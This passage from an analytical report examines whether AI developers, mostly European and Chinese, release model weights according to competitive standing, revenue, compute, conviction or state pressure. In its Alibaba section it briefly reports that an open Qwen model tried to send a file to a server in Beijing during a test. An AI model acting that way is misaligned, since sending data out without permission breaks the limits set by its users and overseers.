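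Researchers who had helped create Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model, founded Black Forest Labs in Germany. In August 2024 they launched their first model, FLUX.1, in three versions. In the company's own tests, the best version, pro, beat the leading models from Midjourney and OpenAI. The company sold access to pro. It published the weights of the second-best version, dev, for non-commercial use, and the weights of schnell, a faster and weaker version, under the Apache 2.0 license.

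Black Forest Labs kept its best version closed while it led in image generation, as the hypothesis predicts. By the time it launched FLUX.2 in November 2025, Google's Nano Banana Pro had taken the lead, but Black Forest Labs kept the same policy. It again kept its best versions closed and published a weaker one for non-commercial use.

The founders had seen a different approach at their previous employer, Stability AI in London, which published Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Stability AI became famous but struggled to earn money from free weights, and in December 2023 it began charging businesses for commercial use of its newer models. Midjourney and OpenAI already had better image models when Stability AI tightened its terms. Sifted attributes the change to the need for revenue.

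The three-tier range works much like Google's split between Gemini and Gemma. Hobbyists and researchers build tools for the free versions, which also advertise the paid one. A business that builds on the dev version must buy a licence before it can sell what it has made.

### Models that taxpayers fund

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the Apertus model on 2 September 2025. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion weights. The consortium published the weights under Apache 2.0, along with the training code, the means to rebuild the training data, and intermediate versions saved during training. It wanted to give researchers, companies and public bodies a model they could inspect, and it covered many languages that commercial developers neglect.

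Apertus was far behind the frontier, scoring about the same on a set of general language tests as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was more than a year older. But the consortium had set out to build a fully open model and had no licensing income to protect, so it would have had no commercial reason to withhold the weights even if the model had performed better. Its release is therefore not evidence that developers open their models because they are behind.

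BLOOM, an earlier public project, came closer to the leading models in size. More than a thousand researchers built it with time on a French public supercomputer, and it had 176 billion weights, about as many as GPT-3. The project published the weights in July 2022 under a licence that barred certain harmful uses, while OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3. But BLOOM was weaker than the best closed models, and no European public project has yet had to decide whether to publish a model that led the world. A government might hesitate to publish one with military uses.

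Public money also does not guarantee full openness. The German government funded OpenGPT-X, which published the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model in 2024. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades how much developers disclose, concluded that the project fell short of its own claims. The index also called Mistral's Large 3 "lightweight on openness" because Mistral disclosed nothing about its training data. Outsiders can study how Apertus was made but not how Large 3 was, although both models' weights are public under the same licence.

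### How much Europe can show

Europe has few independent cases. Mistral made three clear switches between public and private weights for its flagship models for which there is some evidence of a change in standing. It closed its weights in late 2023 while gaining on the frontier, closed them again in May 2025 after slipping back, and opened them in December 2025, when it had probably slipped further. Two of the three switches went the way the hypothesis predicts, if the last is counted generously. With even odds on each switch, at least two would match by chance half the time. The switches are also not independent, because the same founders made them while selling to much the same customers.

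The other companies add variety to the sample but little statistical evidence. Aleph Alpha, a German company that once hoped to rival OpenAI, sold access to its Luminous models and kept their weights private even after GPT-4 far outperformed them. Luminous, like Mistral's Medium 3 and Stability AI's newer models, shows that a company can charge for models that trail the leading ones.

No European developer has led the world in general language models, so the European cases cannot show whether a leader would publish its flagship. Mistral could be a better test of Habibi's version of the argument if it overtook the best free models from China. Its customers would then have no equally good free alternative, and the licence of its next flagship would show whether that was enough to make Mistral close its flagship again.

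## How do Chinese developers decide what to release?

Chinese developers compete both at home and abroad, and a company can be ahead in one market and behind in the other. At home they mostly compete with one another, because OpenAI does not sell directly to users in China and Anthropic has cut off many of its Chinese customers. Abroad, they also compete with the leading American companies. A company's standing at home shows in how many people use its chatbot and how its models rank against other Chinese models, while its global standing shows in how far its models are from the frontier.

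No Chinese developer has clearly led the world in general language models, so none has had to decide whether to give away the best model available. But several have come close, and the hypothesis predicts that they would become less open as they approached the lead.

### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng, who also runs a hedge fund called High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in 2023. The company published its first language models that November and has published the weights of its flagship models ever since, including V3 in December 2024, R1 in January 2025 and V4 in April 2026.

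Liang explained why in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business publication 36Kr. He said that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage when technology is changing fast, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He saw the knowledge DeepSeek's staff built up as its lasting advantage. He thought the company lost nothing by publishing, and said researchers were proud to see others follow their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". When the interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and Mistral had moved from open to closed, he said DeepSeek would not.

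DeepSeek had little to lose by making that promise in 2024, when few people outside the industry had heard of the company. It had more to lose after R1, which was three points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index and made DeepSeek's chatbot the most used in China for a while. DeepSeek kept publishing, and its policy remained the same when it later fell well behind, as one would expect from a lasting conviction. Liang's reasons include some self-interest, since pride in published work helps a company hire and keep researchers, but that benefit does not depend much on rank.

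### Baidu

Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, launched ERNIE Bot in March 2023, ahead of the other big Chinese technology companies. Its chief executive, Robin Li, became the country's best-known defender of closed models. In April 2024 he told a developer conference that open models would fall further and further behind, and that Baidu could shrink its large closed model into small ones that were better than anything available for free. In July he called open models an "IQ tax", Chinese slang for something that only gullible people pay for.

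Baidu was losing ground at home by then. ERNIE Bot had about 13 million monthly users in November 2024, according to the tracking site Aicpb.com, while ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had about 60 million. In February 2025, less than a month after DeepSeek published R1, Baidu announced it would make its chatbot free and publish the weights of its next model, ERNIE 4.5, on 30 June. Li told investors Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that opening the best models could greatly help adoption.

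Baidu kept to that date and published ten versions of ERNIE 4.5 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The release was less generous than Li's remark suggests. Baidu had launched ERNIE 4.5 on 16 March, 106 days earlier, so the release narrowly missed the three-month limit for an open flagship. In April it had launched an improved version, ERNIE 4.5 Turbo, whose weights it kept private. Like Meta with Muse Spark Open, Baidu published a model that had recently been its best.

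Baidu then closed its next generation of models. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, an April 2026 article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes ERNIE 5.0 as closed and built into Baidu's own products, although older ERNIE models are public. When Baidu launched ERNIE 5.0 in January 2026, the model ranked eighth in the world and first among Chinese models in Arena's user votes.

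Baidu is the best Chinese example of openness following competitive standing, if standing means rank within China. It kept its models closed when it was an early leader, opened up after losing users, and closed again once it had a highly ranked model. But Baidu had been losing users for months before February 2025 without showing any sign of changing its policy. The change seems to have been prompted by DeepSeek's success, which every other Chinese developer saw at the same time.

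### Moonshot AI

Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, told the journalist Zhang Xiaojun in early 2024 that a company with a leading model would probably be unwise to open-source it. He added that companies that had fallen behind were more likely to do so, because their models were worth nothing otherwise.

Moonshot was then selling access to closed models, and its Kimi chatbot was popular in China because it could read very long documents. Kimi was the country's third most used chatbot in August 2024, but after DeepSeek's rise it fell to seventh by June 2025, according to Aicpb.com. The following month, Moonshot published Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights.

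In a blog post soon afterwards, Moonshot engineer Justin Wong gave several reasons for releasing K2 openly. He wrote that the release helped the company's reputation, because a closed K2 would have received much less attention. Outsiders had also quickly made adaptations that Moonshot did not have the staff to make. Finally, he argued that publishing the model forced the company to make the model itself good, because it could not use the software of a hosted service to hide weaknesses. Up to this point, Moonshot had behaved as Yang's remark implied.

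A year later, Moonshot had nearly caught up with the leaders and was still publishing its models' weights. It unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but trailed Claude Fable 5, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Demand was so high that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers after three days. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that publishing the weights would let other companies serve users Moonshot didn't have enough computers to serve. Moonshot did not comment.

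Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched on 23 October, came closer still. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported on launch day that it scored 55 on the version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index then in use, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google, both at 53. That put Moonshot second in the world on the index and first in China. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November and did so, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

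The gap looked much wider on the index that Artificial Analysis introduced four days later, but Moonshot had already made its promise. Moonshot's own tests also suggested a small gap. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reported 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Moonshot had less to lose by releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro because the model is Kimi K3 with a great deal of extra training, and competitors already had Kimi K3. Moonshot also says it reduced the model's hacking skills by cutting some of the training data (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A developer worried about misuse can weaken a model in this way and still release it.

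Even so, Moonshot's record since 2025 is strong evidence against the hypothesis. The company published its flagship model at every stage as it moved from well behind the frontier to very near it. In China, it rose over the same period from seventh place among chatbots to having the top-ranked model. This record does not refute the bolder version of the hypothesis, because Kimi K3.1 Pro never took first place overall.

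### Z.ai

Z.ai, which most Chinese sources call Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. It published small models from 2023 but kept its January 2024 flagship, GLM-4, closed. It began publishing flagships with GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and continued with GLM-5 in February 2026, both under the permissive MIT licence.

In March 2026 Z.ai launched GLM-5-Turbo, a faster model for AI agents, without publishing the weights. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, then told investors that customers who had planned to run open models on their own servers were gradually switching to Z.ai's hosted service. Hwang, a reporter for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, wrote that Zhang also said the company no longer had to rely on open source to become known abroad. A company that releases weights for publicity has less reason to do so once it is well known.

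Zhang's remarks were a poor guide to what Z.ai did next. GLM-5-Turbo was a variant, not the flagship, and Z.ai had said at launch that it would use what it learned from the model in its next open release. It published GLM-5.1 in April. In June it announced GLM-5.2, its most capable model so far, and promised the weights under the MIT licence within about a week (DoNews' *智谱GLM-5.2今晚全量开放，下周开源并上线API* (2026)). Z.ai said in the announcement that developers needed open, stable AI infrastructure. Anthropic had just suspended two of its models on US government orders, so it was also a good time to offer customers a model that nobody could switch off.

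Z.ai was also competing on price. In *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, Minxiao Chang (2026) describes Chinese companies as trying to win users put off by the rising price of American models. A subscription to Z.ai's coding service cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans.

Shen (2026) reports in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* that GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to rank among the top three in the world on a major benchmark. That means Z.ai published the weights of this flagship model when the company's standing was higher than it had ever been.

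The terms have since become stricter. In August Z.ai released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which it had tested anonymously as Ox Alpha (TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026)). The weights of the full GLM-5.3 are also public, but its Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, lists Z.ai's own licence instead of MIT. In October Amazon's Bedrock service began offering GLM-5.3 and sharing the revenue with Z.ai, according to a headline in the business newspaper 第一财经 (Yicai). Amazon could have hosted the model without paying under an MIT licence, but a custom licence can give a developer more bargaining power.

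Z.ai has not yet settled the release status of its newest flagship, GLM-5.4. Subscribers to its coding service got access on 23 November (TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026)). Other customers got access on 2 December, when Z.ai opened the API at the previous model's price (IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026)). Z.ai said it would publish the weights "responsibly after completing necessary safety hardening" (quoted in Willison's *GLM-5.4* (2026)). Mistral began hosting the model on its own cloud on 2 December, but this does not show that the weights are public, since Z.ai could have supplied them privately.

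Z.ai has until 23 February 2027 to meet the three-month limit. Keeping GLM-5.4 closed would not support the hypothesis, since the model is far behind the frontier and trails Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai's next model might be a better test. Z.ai has said that the model will be much larger and arrive soon, according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026).

### Alibaba

Alibaba, an online retailer that also owns China's largest cloud business, has published Qwen models since August 2023 but kept a separate Max line closed for most of that time. On 24 September 2025, at its annual cloud conference, chief executive Eddie Wu said that Qwen would take an open path and become the Android of the AI era. At the same event, Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max, its first model with more than a trillion weights, and kept it closed. The comparison with Android fits because Google gives away the basic phone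 software but keeps its most valuable apps and services proprietary.

Alibaba became more closed in the spring of 2026. Around the beginning of April it launched Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles text, images, sound and video, and Qwen3.6-Plus, which is mainly for coding. It offered both only through its own services, although it had published the weights of the previous Omni model. According to Hwang, Alibaba Cloud's explanation was that developers had downloaded the Omni models relatively little. That is a reason to withhold the weights of Qwen3.5-Omni, but it does not explain withholding those of Qwen3.6-Plus.

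Chujie Zheng, a Qwen researcher, gave a more general explanation on X. According to Hwang, Zheng said that building the best-performing flagship possible was always the top priority, and that releasing smaller, less competitive models was not particularly important or urgent. Zheng was describing how the team spent its time, so the remark does not show that Alibaba closed its flagships because they were good. Alibaba did publish smaller Qwen3.6 models with 27 and 35 billion weights later in April. Ollie Chang notes that it also raised some cloud and storage prices by up to 34% that spring, which suggests that it wanted to earn more from AI.

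Several senior people left the Qwen team during this period. Lin Junyang, its technical leader and its best-known representative among open-source developers, announced in early March that he was stepping down. In June DoNews reported that Zhou Jingren, the Alibaba chief scientist who had overseen Qwen, had also asked to leave, but the report was unconfirmed and DoNews generates its short news items automatically. The departures may have weakened support for openness inside the company, but Alibaba had already decided to keep Qwen3-Max closed six months before Lin left, and it published its most capable model five months after.

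Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August 2026 and promised to publish its weights the following week, the first time it had offered to do so for a Max model (于, *阿里Qwen3.8-Max模型发布*, 2026). It published them late on 12 August (凤凰网科技, *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重*, 2026). The hosted version has some extra features for business use, and Qwen's Hugging Face page lists a special licence for the model.

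Qwen3.8-Max immediately became the top Chinese model for text in Arena's user votes, though it trailed several Anthropic models (*Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026)). By that measure, Alibaba therefore led its Chinese rivals when it opened its flagship. It may have done so because Moonshot had just published Kimi K3, which gave customers a strong free alternative. That explanation is in line with Habibi's theory.

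The same reasoning does not hold for Alibaba's launch of Qwen4-Max on 16 November. Alibaba kept the weights private and promised to publish only smaller versions, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had been free to download for 12 days, scored 67.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Alibaba's own charts, against 48.5% for Qwen4-Max. On another coding test, DeepSWE, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.2% (Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). If Alibaba's executives trusted the tests on which Qwen4-Max did well, they may have believed that they were ahead of the free models and close to the frontier. Arena's independent ranking of AI agents did not support that view, as Qwen4-Max came 18th.

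Safety concerns might also have influenced Alibaba's decision to stay closed. In October the Canadian developer Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test. Alibaba removed training data that would have improved Qwen4-Max's ability to attack computer systems. Сизов (2026), in *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту*, links these precautions to several incidents that had raised concern about open-weight models. Moonshot took similar precautions and still published, so the precautions alone do not explain Alibaba's decision.

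### Tencent and ByteDance

Tencent, the owner of WeChat, has switched between open and closed flagship models. It published the 389 billion weights of Hunyuan-Large in November 2024 but kept its leading 2025 models closed. ChinaTalk reported in early April 2026 that Tencent still offered its flagship language models only through its own cloud. Later that month, Tencent published the weights of a new model, Hy3 preview. It launched Hunyuan 4 in November, but it is not clear whether the weights are public. Tencent has usually been a follower in China and worldwide, so its rank does little to explain these changes.

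ByteDance has been much more consistent. It keeps the models behind its Doubao chatbot closed and publishes smaller ones, such as Seed-OSS, which has 36 billion weights and was released in August 2025. It did not open its flagship when DeepSeek overtook Doubao as China's most popular chatbot in early 2025. Doubao regained first place that August, with 157 million monthly users to DeepSeek's 143 million, according to the research firm QuestMobile.

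Chinese companies are more competitive in video generation than in language, and they are also more closed in video. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0, made by the video platform Kuaishou, are among the best video models in the world, and ChinaTalk notes that both are closed. Alibaba published its Wan video models up to version 2.2 in July 2025, then kept version 2.5 closed. This fits the hypothesis, but Kling was also one of the few AI products in China that was already profitable, so Kuaishou would have had a good reason to keep it closed regardless of its rank.

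### The forecast of April 2026

Just after Alibaba and Z.ai launched their closed models, ChinaTalk argued that Chinese companies were moving to closed models because they needed revenue and investors, and that the enthusiasm for openness DeepSeek had inspired in 2025 was fading. It added that even an impressive DeepSeek V4 would not change the other companies' finances. ChinaTalk expected some open releases to continue, mostly smaller models and ones "not quite at the Chinese frontier".

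The table shows the main Chinese flagships with a known standing from the eight months that followed.

| Launch in 2026 | Model | Standing in China | Standing in the world | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | First on one major benchmark | In the top three on the same benchmark | Yes, MIT licence |
| 17 July | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Near the top | 95 days behind the frontier when the weights came out | Yes |
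| 3 August | Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | First in Arena's text ranking | Behind several Anthropic models | Yes, after 9 days, under its own licence |
| 23 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | First on the Intelligence Index | Second, three points behind | Yes, after 12 days |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | Behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench | 18th in Arena's ranking of AI agents | No |
| 23 November | GLM-5.4 (Z.ai) | Behind MiniMax-M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 points behind on the new Intelligence Index | Promised |

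The forecast was wrong about the start-ups. Moonshot and Z.ai released the weights of their flagship models through the summer and autumn, and those models were at the Chinese frontier. If MiniMax has not published M4's weights, the best Chinese model may now be closed, but M4 leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by only one point, which is too little to vindicate the forecast.

ChinaTalk also expected investors to prefer closed models, but in at least two cases they welcomed open ones. Z.ai's share price jumped when it opened GLM-5.2, and Alibaba's rose 7% in Hong Kong on the day it launched Qwen3.8-Max and promised the weights. Investors may have been reacting to the quality of the models, but openness evidently did not deter them.

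The forecast was more accurate about the large companies. ByteDance kept its flagship closed, and there is no known release of ERNIE 5.0's weights. Alibaba released one open flagship in August, then went back to keeping its flagship closed and opening smaller models, as ChinaTalk had described in April. The need for revenue also affects how companies release open models. Moonshot now sells access for a week or two before releasing the weights, and Alibaba and Z.ai have written their own licences for models they might once have published under Apache or MIT terms.

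A reader's comment under the article was closer to what happened than the headline was. The reader saw the closed launches as an early sign of a years-long shift toward a mix of open and closed models, and predicted that China might still produce far more open models than the United States.

### Rank at home and rank in the world

The verdicts below use the same rule as those for the American developers.

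| Case | Change in standing | Change in policy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2023 to 2026 | Rose from obscurity to three points behind the frontier, then fell back | None; open throughout | Does not fit |
| Baidu, 2023 to 2026 | Lost its early lead at home, then had the top-ranked Chinese model | Closed, then partly open, then closed | Fits, on rank at home |
| Moonshot, 2024 to July 2025 | Fell from third to seventh in chatbot use at home | Closed to open | Fits, on rank at home |
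| Moonshot, July 2025 to 2026 | Rose to first in China and second in the world | None; stayed open | Does not fit |
| Z.ai, 2025 to 2026 | Rose to the world's top three on one benchmark, then slipped | Stayed open, with a stricter licence; GLM-5.4 pending | Does not fit so far |
| Alibaba, January to September 2025 | Gap to the frontier on Epoch AI's index shrank, then grew slightly | Closed, then open, then closed | Does not fit, though the changes are within the margin of error |
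| Alibaba, August to November 2026 | Led in China on Arena, then had mixed results | Open to closed | Undecided |
| Tencent, 2024 to 2026 | No clear change | Open, closed, then open again; Hunyuan 4 unconfirmed | Undecided |
| ByteDance, 2024 to 2026 | Lost first place in chatbot use at home, then regained it | None; closed throughout | Does not fit |

Only Baidu and Moonshot fit the pattern, and only when standing is measured by rank within China. Both opened their models after losing users to competitors. Distance from the frontier explains almost none of the changes in release policy. Even these two cases are weaker evidence than they look, because both companies acted within six months of R1, when DeepSeek, a small competitor, had just become world-famous by giving its model away. A company that wasn't losing users might have drawn the same lesson. Moonshot kept publishing after its fortunes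 recovered, which suggests that DeepSeek's example mattered more to it than its rank. Baidu went back to closed flagships within a year.

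## Is standing the cause, or do money, business model, conviction and the state explain more?

DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic each kept one policy while their standing changed a great deal, so standing cannot be the whole explanation. A developer's policy may also depend on whether it needs revenue, owns a product that sells better when models are cheap, or is short of computers, and on its convictions and pressure from the state.

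### Five other explanations

ChinaTalk's April 2026 article made the strongest case for revenue as the explanation. It argued that Alibaba and Z.ai were closing models because "teams training Chinese AI models need to make money" and investors would not cover their costs. The Japanese investor Masayoshi Son had put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI and nothing into Chinese AI. Gulf investors had put about $15 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic, but only about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai.

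If money explains openness, a developer closes its models when funds are short, whatever its rank, and can afford to publish them when someone else covers its costs. DeepSeek fits, since its founder also runs a hedge fund. But OpenAI and Anthropic raised far more than any Chinese start-up and kept their models closed. A broader version of the explanation also accounts for these two companies. It holds that any company planning to make its money by selling access keeps its models closed. This version is harder to refute, because almost every developer sells access to something.

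The argument from complements is that a company's openness depends on what else it sells. Jamison and Yu summarise a 2025 theory by Leisten in which a developer gains from publishing if hosting or partnerships with businesses are profitable enough. Companies with cloud or chip businesses would therefore publish whatever their rank, and companies that sell only models would not. Nvidia fits this prediction. Amazon, which owns a large cloud business, kept its Nova models closed and did not fit until it published Ergo in December 2026. Google does not fit, because it also owns a large cloud business and keeps Gemini closed. Nor do Moonshot and DeepSeek, which publish their flagships but own no comparable business.

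Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that limited computing power helps explain why Chinese developers publish their weights. American export controls have restricted their access to advanced chips since 2022, and publishing lets a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that hosting companies have already paid for. If this is right, developers should publish when they have more customers than their computers can serve and close when they get enough chips. But Chan said that the chip restrictions do not fully explain Chinese openness, and Moonshot had been publishing its flagship models for a year before it had to turn subscribers away.

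Conviction can lead a developer to favour open or closed models. Mark Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay is among the fullest recent statements of the case for openness. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026), he argued that most other laboratories build AI for companies and governments, so large institutions will gain power over individuals if those laboratories lead. Anthropic's concern about dangerous models favours keeping them closed. If conviction drives a developer's policy, the policy should change when its leaders are replaced or reassess the danger, but not when its competitive rank changes.

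The effect of safety concerns is hard to separate from the effect of standing. Meta tested Muse Spark Open against its own safety framework and published the weights after the model met the required thresholds. A rule like this blocks very capable models, and the most capable models are the ones near the frontier. In Habibi's regression, a model's own score had no detectable effect once its lead over the best free model was included, which is evidence against the idea that developers withhold everything above a fixed level of capability. But a developer worried about marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what people can already download, would also pay attention to that lead, so it would look the same in these data as a developer protecting its licence income.

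The argument that the state drives openness policy concerns China. Krywko reports that President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026. The five-year plan approved that March also promotes open source. Two weeks after the conference, the state-run Global Times praised Alibaba and MiniMax for promising to publish new models. In *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*, Zhang (2026) says a growing number of companies are making the same choice. If Beijing directed these decisions, Chinese developers should open and close their models together, regardless of their competitive rank.

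ByteDance kept its flagship closed throughout, and Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max four months after Xi's speech. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese officials took up the language of open source after companies had already succeeded with it, that they often use it as a metaphor for China's approach to development, and that little public money has followed. It also suggests that companies may avoid openly contradicting the Party's message, which could explain why some still publish smaller models after closing their best ones. In the United States, by contrast, a company pressed the government. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg asked for lower American barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones.

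### Why the measure has to come first

Someone who already knows what a developer did can usually find a measure of standing that explains it. Meta was a follower by rank when it closed Muse Spark, but it had moved closer to the frontier on Epoch AI's index. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, it was second in the world, three points behind the leader. Four days later, a new version of the same index put the gap at 12 points. A writer could make Moonshot fit the hypothesis by choosing the 12-point gap, or contradict it by choosing the three-point gap.

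Someone free to choose how to measure standing will probably find a measure that fits the prediction. Suppose there are four: distance from the frontier, world rank, rank at home, and lead over the best free model. If each had an even chance of moving in the predicted direction, independently of the others, at least one would do so in 15 out of 16 cases. Real measures tend to move together, so the true figure is lower, but still well above one half. Allowing for the standing that executives *expected* to reach makes the problem worse, because outsiders can seldom check those expectations.

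The table below therefore uses only one measure. It compares each flagship's distance from the best available model at launch with that of the developer's previous flagship. The scores come from Epoch AI's index, or from MMLU for Mistral's early models. If no comparable scores exist, the verdict is "unclear", even when another measure would fit.

The gap at launch may differ from the gap when the company decided how open to make the model. Jamison and Yu assume that companies make this decision long before release, because training and safety work take months. Some companies decide later. Meta, for example, launched Muse Spark 1.3 without having decided whether to publish it. The gap on the day of the decision would be a better measure, but outsiders rarely know the date.

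A condition that stayed the same cannot explain why a policy changed when it did. Each of the other explanations therefore scores "yes" only if the relevant condition changed before the policy, in the right direction, and there is direct evidence of it. It scores "partly" if the evidence is indirect or covers only some of the change. For example, revenue scores "partly" where a developer published its weights but charged large commercial users, because the need for money explains the charge but not the decision to publish.

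| Change of policy | Standing | Revenue | Complement | Computing shortage | Conviction or safety | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI closes, 2020 | Unclear | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Mistral closes, December 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Mistral opens for non-commercial use, July 2024 | No | Partly | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Alibaba opens, April 2025 | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Unclear |
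| Mistral closes, May 2025 | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Baidu opens, June 2025 | Unclear | No | No | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Moonshot opens, July 2025 | Unclear | No | No | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| OpenAI publishes smaller models, August 2025 | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Alibaba closes, September 2025 | No | Unclear | No | No | No | No |
| Mistral opens, December 2025 | Partly | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | No |
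| Meta closes, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Alibaba opens, August 2026 | Unclear | Partly | No | Unclear | No | Partly |
| Meta opens Muse Spark 1.2, October 2026 | Unclear | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Alibaba closes, November 2026 | Unclear | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |

Standing clearly explains only two of the fourteen changes and fails to explain five. Some of these verdicts are harsh. OpenAI's closure in 2020 looks like a leader protecting its lead, but only if model size counts as standing, since no common index covers both GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2025 OpenAI was at or near the frontier both before and after it published its smaller models, so its gap to the frontier did not change. But its lead over other developers had shrunk, as Sam Altman himself mentioned. The two Alibaba changes from 2025 that standing fails to explain are within Epoch AI's margin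 of error. A more lenient measure would raise the score for standing, but switching to it now would mean choosing the measure to suit the results, which fixing it in advance was meant to prevent.

Revenue is a better explanation, but only for closures. It explains three of the six closures at least fairly directly and two more in part. It doesn't fully explain any of the eight openings, and it doesn't explain five of them at all. Baidu even made its chatbot free when it promised to publish ERNIE 4.5.

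The column for complements is almost empty because companies rarely gain or lose a line of business. Alibaba owned the same cloud business when it opened Qwen3.8-Max and when it closed Qwen4-Max. Complements may explain why Nvidia is more open than Anthropic, but they explain very little about why a company changes its openness policy.

State direction explains openness policies poorly outside China. It fails even for OpenAI's gpt-oss, the American case with the most plausible timing. OpenAI published gpt-oss two weeks after the White House encouraged American open-weight models in a July 2025 plan, but Altman had called for a new open-source strategy almost six months before the plan.

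None of the five explanations accounts well for the openings, but each opening came after another company had released a strong free model. Meta published Llama 3.1 the day before Mistral Large 2 came out, DeepSeek published R1 before all five openings in 2025, and Moonshot published Kimi K3 shortly before Alibaba and Meta made their promises in August 2026. A strong free model reduces what a closed one can earn, as in Habibi's theory. It can also set an example for other companies. ChinaTalk describes the whole Chinese industry as spending 2025 trying to match DeepSeek's impact.

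This pattern is itself an explanation found after the fact, and it is weaker than it looks. Strong free models now come out so often that one precedes almost any event, including the closures. Mistral closed Medium 3 four months after R1 appeared, and Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max 12 days after Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Cases in which the explanations disagree

Most of the changes fit two or three explanations at once. A few cases are more useful because the explanations predict different things.

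Anthropic was small and behind OpenAI when it began selling Claude, so the standing hypothesis predicts that it would have been fairly open, but it never was. Revenue and safety motives both predict a closed model, but a company that cared only about income would have started selling Claude in 2022, when Anthropic had a working version and chose not to. The delay is evidence that the safety concern was real, although holding back a product is a different decision from holding back weights.

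Revenue explains Meta's closed launch of Muse Spark better than standing does, because the reported plans for a paid model came before Meta's measured standing improved. But revenue is a less certain explanation for Zuckerberg's retreat from openness, which came before both the reported plans and the improvement, as far as the public record shows.

Nvidia is in a strong position when it publishes its models, but because of its chips. The complement explanation predicts that Nvidia would keep publishing even if Nemotron became the best model in the world, while the standing hypothesis predicts that it would stop. Nemotron has never been close enough to the frontier to test these predictions.

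Moonshot is the hardest case to explain by either standing or revenue, since it published Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro when it had valuable models to sell and was preparing for a stock market listing. Its licence partly explains the decision. 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, from Tencent's technology news service, describes the K3 licence as similar to the permissive MIT licence, with one large exception. A company that hosts models as a business and, together with its affiliates, takes in more than $20 million over twelve months must negotiate a separate agreement.

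Moonshot is using that clause to ask for royalties. It has asked for up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3 on their clouds, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), which cites Reuters. The talks were at an early stage in August. The two sides had not agreed on which revenue to count, what usage data Moonshot would receive, or how to audit the hosts' sales, according to 腾讯科技. Some smaller hosting companies had already signed similar agreements.

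Suppose customers spend $10 million on K3 through an outside host. At the full 30% share, Moonshot would receive $3 million and pay nothing for computers. If it served those customers itself, it would receive all $10 million, but it would be worse off than under the hosting deal if the computers cost more than $7 million. If it had no spare computers, it couldn't serve those customers itself and would earn nothing from them. At least ten hosting companies offered K3 by late August, and many ran it on their own machines.

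So revenue and a shortage of computers can together explain why Moonshot publishes, even though they seem to predict opposite policies. The arrangement depends on large hosts obeying the licence, and agreements with the three big American clouds were uncertain. It also dates from 2026, so it cannot explain why Moonshot first opened Kimi K2 a year earlier.

### Standing may work through revenue

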